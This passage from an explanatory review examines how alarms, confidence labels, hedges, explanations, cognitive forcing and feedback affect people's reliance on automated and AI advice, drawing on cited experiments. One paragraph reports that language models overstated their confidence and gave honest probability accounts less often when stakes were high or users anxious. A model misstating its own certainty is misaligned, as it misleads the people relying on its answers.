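| Signal | Dangerous vessels | Safe vessels | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (above the high threshold) | 60 | 10 | 86% |
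| Amber (between the thresholds) | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| None (below the low threshold) | 10 | 60 | 14% |

If the crew acts on every red alarm, takes no action when there is no alarm, and checks the 60 amber cases on radar without error, it judges 180 of 200 vessels correctly. With only the low threshold, the crew would have 130 identical alarms, and if it checked 60 of them at random, it would judge about 168 vessels correctly.

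A *confidence display* does the same with a number or label for each answer. It helps only if the stated confidence is accurate. Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 cases and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". A doctor who is right 70% of the time on both the "sure" and the "unsure" cases follows the aid's "sure" answers and decides the other cases alone.

| Labels | "Sure" answers that are right | "Unsure" answers that are right | Doctor's correct answers |
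|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 57 of 60 | 23 of 40 | 85 |
| Random | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 76 |
| Always "sure" | 80 of 100 | – | 80 |

The doctor gets five more answers right with the accurate labels than by always following the aid, and four fewer with the random labels. Showing "80%" beside every answer would match the aid's average accuracy but be no more useful than labelling every answer "sure".

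Accurate confidence isn't enough, though. In Bartlett and McCarley's dot-sorting task, showing students the strength of the aid's evidence didn't help in any format. Benchmark figures and traffic lights did help the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

The results may differ because of what people could do with the cue. The students had to weigh a number against a vague impression of some dots, whereas the physicians could reconsider the case and Schuler's participants could open the images. A cue may therefore work better when it shows people where to look than when it requires them to combine two uncertain judgements. Even then, people need time to look, as Wickens and Colcombe's pilots did when the three-level alarm slowed them down during difficult steering.

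Language models pose a further problem, because one answer can contain several claims of varying certainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and a language model's answers, four of which were right. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or text in which darker red marked less certain words.

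| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy or helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Highlighting words made people follow the model more, by about six points, whether its answer was right or wrong. The diagram made people check the answers less. They clicked on the model's sources for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and did fewer web searches. They seem to have used the scores in place of evidence.

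Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with good uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reflect current methods, which are often overconfident. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the scores a designer could easily add to a chatbot, but not of accurate scores. They also calculated the scores differently for each display, so the format may not be the only reason the results differed between displays.

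### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also express uncertainty in words. In the experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight medical questions. All but one group saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). People could also use any other source. The table shows how often their final answers were right.

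| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

The group that saw first-person hedges was significantly more accurate overall than the group that saw no hedges. It rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The hedges therefore seemed to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the researchers had assigned them at random and a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

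Hedging looks less helpful when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within the same group. A general hedge lowered the share of people who followed the AI's answer from 95% to 83% when the answer was right, and from 67% to 52% when it was wrong. Neither hedged group was significantly more accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones.

The first-person group's advantage must therefore have another source. This group also resisted unhedged wrong answers better than people who never saw a hedge (44% against 33%), so seeing a few hedges may have made people more careful throughout. This explanation is tentative because the analysis that separated right from wrong AI answers was exploratory.

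Random hedges also did little harm here because the AI was wrong half the time. With the general hedge, people's accuracy fell by about 12 points when the AI was right and rose by about 15 points when it was wrong. At those rates, hedging at random improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than 12 / (12 + 15) = 44% of questions. It would lower accuracy with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

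Hedging has other drawbacks. People spent 2.2 minutes on an answer with a general hedge and 1.8 minutes on one without. First-person hedges lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5 but barely changed how trustworthy they thought it was.

Reliance depends heavily on how an answer words its confidence. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so smaller gaps between phrases may be due to chance.

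If wording has this much influence, it should match how likely the answer is to be right. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research in which models' hedges did not reliably match their underlying certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Newer models may do better, and researchers have since improved the match between hedges and certainty with a training method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. But the same paper reports that models explained probability less often when the situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious, which is when an honest account of the odds matters most.

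### Explanations and disclosed limits

An explanation should help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice if they can use it to spot bad reasoning. The highlighted words in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review task helped slightly. In other experiments, people accepted wrong answers even when the explanation contained a clue to the mistake.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Anyone who compared the list with the picture could see that an obvious food was missing.

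People found the right ingredient on 49% of these meals without the AI, but on 8% when they had its suggestion and explanation. The explanation dealt mainly with the replacement, so people may have checked whether the new ingredient was a good one without checking whether the AI had picked the right ingredient to replace. Showing the AI's confidence when it was low made no detectable difference.

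People may be more likely to notice that an answer is wrong when its explanation contradicts itself, a clue that a fluent, consistent explanation doesn't give. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* lists such inconsistencies among the features that shaped people's reliance in a study where they thought aloud while using a chatbot.

Designers can also tell people about an aid's limits before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK who had no expert role in diagnosis. Each person saw 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma risk score, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

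One group saw no examples before the task. Three others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's output.

The choice of examples had little effect. Compared with showing no examples, disclosing the limits changed people's ratings of individual cases, but not their scores on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for differences between the groups. It affected the calibration of trust in individual cases on only three of the researchers' six measures of AI performance. Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told participants which predictions were right.

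The set of 15 cases that a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people picked up on the quality of the predictions. But part of this result is automatic, because calibration would differ between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. Someone who rates every prediction at 70 is 10 points off if the AI was right on 80% of the cases and 20 points off if it was right on 50%. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

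For the same reason, the study can't show whether disclosure helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones. A person who gives every prediction the same rating can be perfectly calibrated to a set without being able to do this. Participants also didn't have to act on any prediction. The disclosure was general, and knowing that a blurred photograph can mislead the AI helps only if people can tell when a particular photograph is blurred enough to do so.

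### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means arranging a decision so that people have to think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions in the meal task. Some people chose ingredients on their own first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion. Some saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, a design based partly on the finding that a slow algorithm can help people judge its accuracy.

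The three versions didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them. It also combines the two designs that showed explanations at once, with and without the AI's confidence.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

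Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people without the AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse on the meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%.

By this estimate, forcing helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, since their accuracy rose 19 points on wrong suggestions and fell only five on right ones. But most suggestions were right, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. At these rates, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the aid is wrong more than 5 / (5 + 19) = 21% of the time. The five-point loss could be due to chance, so the true threshold could be much lower. Still, a designer should test whether forcing helps with an accurate aid before imposing it on every decision.

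Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 13 meals adds up to six and a half minutes, in a study that took people 15 minutes on average. Answering first slowed people down in the alien-medicine experiment when they worked with timers.

Users found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 for immediate explanations). They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but those differences weren't significant. Across the study, people who rated the system higher on trust and preference did worse when its suggestions were wrong. A company that chooses a design by user preference could therefore choose the one that does the least to protect users from wrong suggestions.

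The benefit also varied with *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait and found that forcing helped both high and low scorers find the right ingredient when the AI had missed it. But only high scorers became significantly better at the whole task, which also required choosing the best replacement.

Later work has given mixed results. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to write their own response before they saw the AI's. This didn't give the protection the researchers had hoped for, and people relied on the AI more when they didn't have to write first. The paper suggests that they found writing first too tiring and compensated by relying on the AI afterwards. If so, a test that looks only at decisions where people have to write first will overstate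 the benefit.

The same paper recommends forcing people to think only when the AI isn't highly confident. That would save effort, but it would fail when the AI is confident and wrong, so it again depends on the AI's confidence being accurate.

Forcing could also mean asking people to argue against the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says earlier research showed that overreliance falls when people have to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. This research appears to be the meal experiment, but none of the three designs in that experiment asked people to do this. They gave people a chance to form their own view, which is a different task for someone who starts without one.

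Some researchers have tried to design explanations that prompt people to reason for themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it explained the causes. It also cites work by de Jong and colleagues on reducing overreliance with partial explanations, which leave people to complete the reasoning.

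### Training with failures, and feedback

The life-support experiments suggest that letting people see an aid fail during training is a sensible precaution against the first-failure effect. A lecture is a weaker substitute because it reduced only commission errors in Skitka's experiment.

Failure training can also make people trust a good aid too little, because a short course has to show the aid failing far more often than it will on the job. Under Guo and Yang's updating rule, with the starting values and weights used earlier, 20 successes raise trust from 0.67 to 0.91. If five of the 20 practice cases are failures, trust falls to 0.57. Trainees might then doubt an aid that fails once in a thousand cases as much as one that fails once in four.

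Practice failures should resemble the ones that happen at work, including the signs that reveal them, so that trainees learn to tell when the automation is wrong. The crew of the Royal Majesty needed practice in noticing the letters "DR" on a small screen while the map looked normal. Instructors should also tell trainees that failures are artificially common in the exercises. By contrast, training that just makes people more willing to take advice helps only if the advice deserves more weight. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, mentions a course from research on human advisors that reduced people's biases by having them learn from observation, and also made them take more advice.

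Feedback on the job can correct a wrong impression left by training. Students in Jones and colleagues' study adjusted their reliance to a chatbot's record only when they saw the right answers. Schuler credits feedback after each trial for the similar results of informed and uninformed students, although that experiment had no group without feedback for comparison. An overall record mostly helps people judge how much to trust the aid, but they need to see what its mistakes have in common to learn which answers to doubt.

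Feedback can also be one-sided. Suppose a clinic takes a biopsy only when a program flags a skin lesion. Doctors learn about every false alarm within days, but may learn about a missed cancer months later or never. They will become sceptical when the program flags a lesion but continue to trust it when it doesn't, even if missed cancers are the bigger problem. If a specialist reviewed a random sample of the unflagged lesions, doctors would have evidence about both kinds of error.
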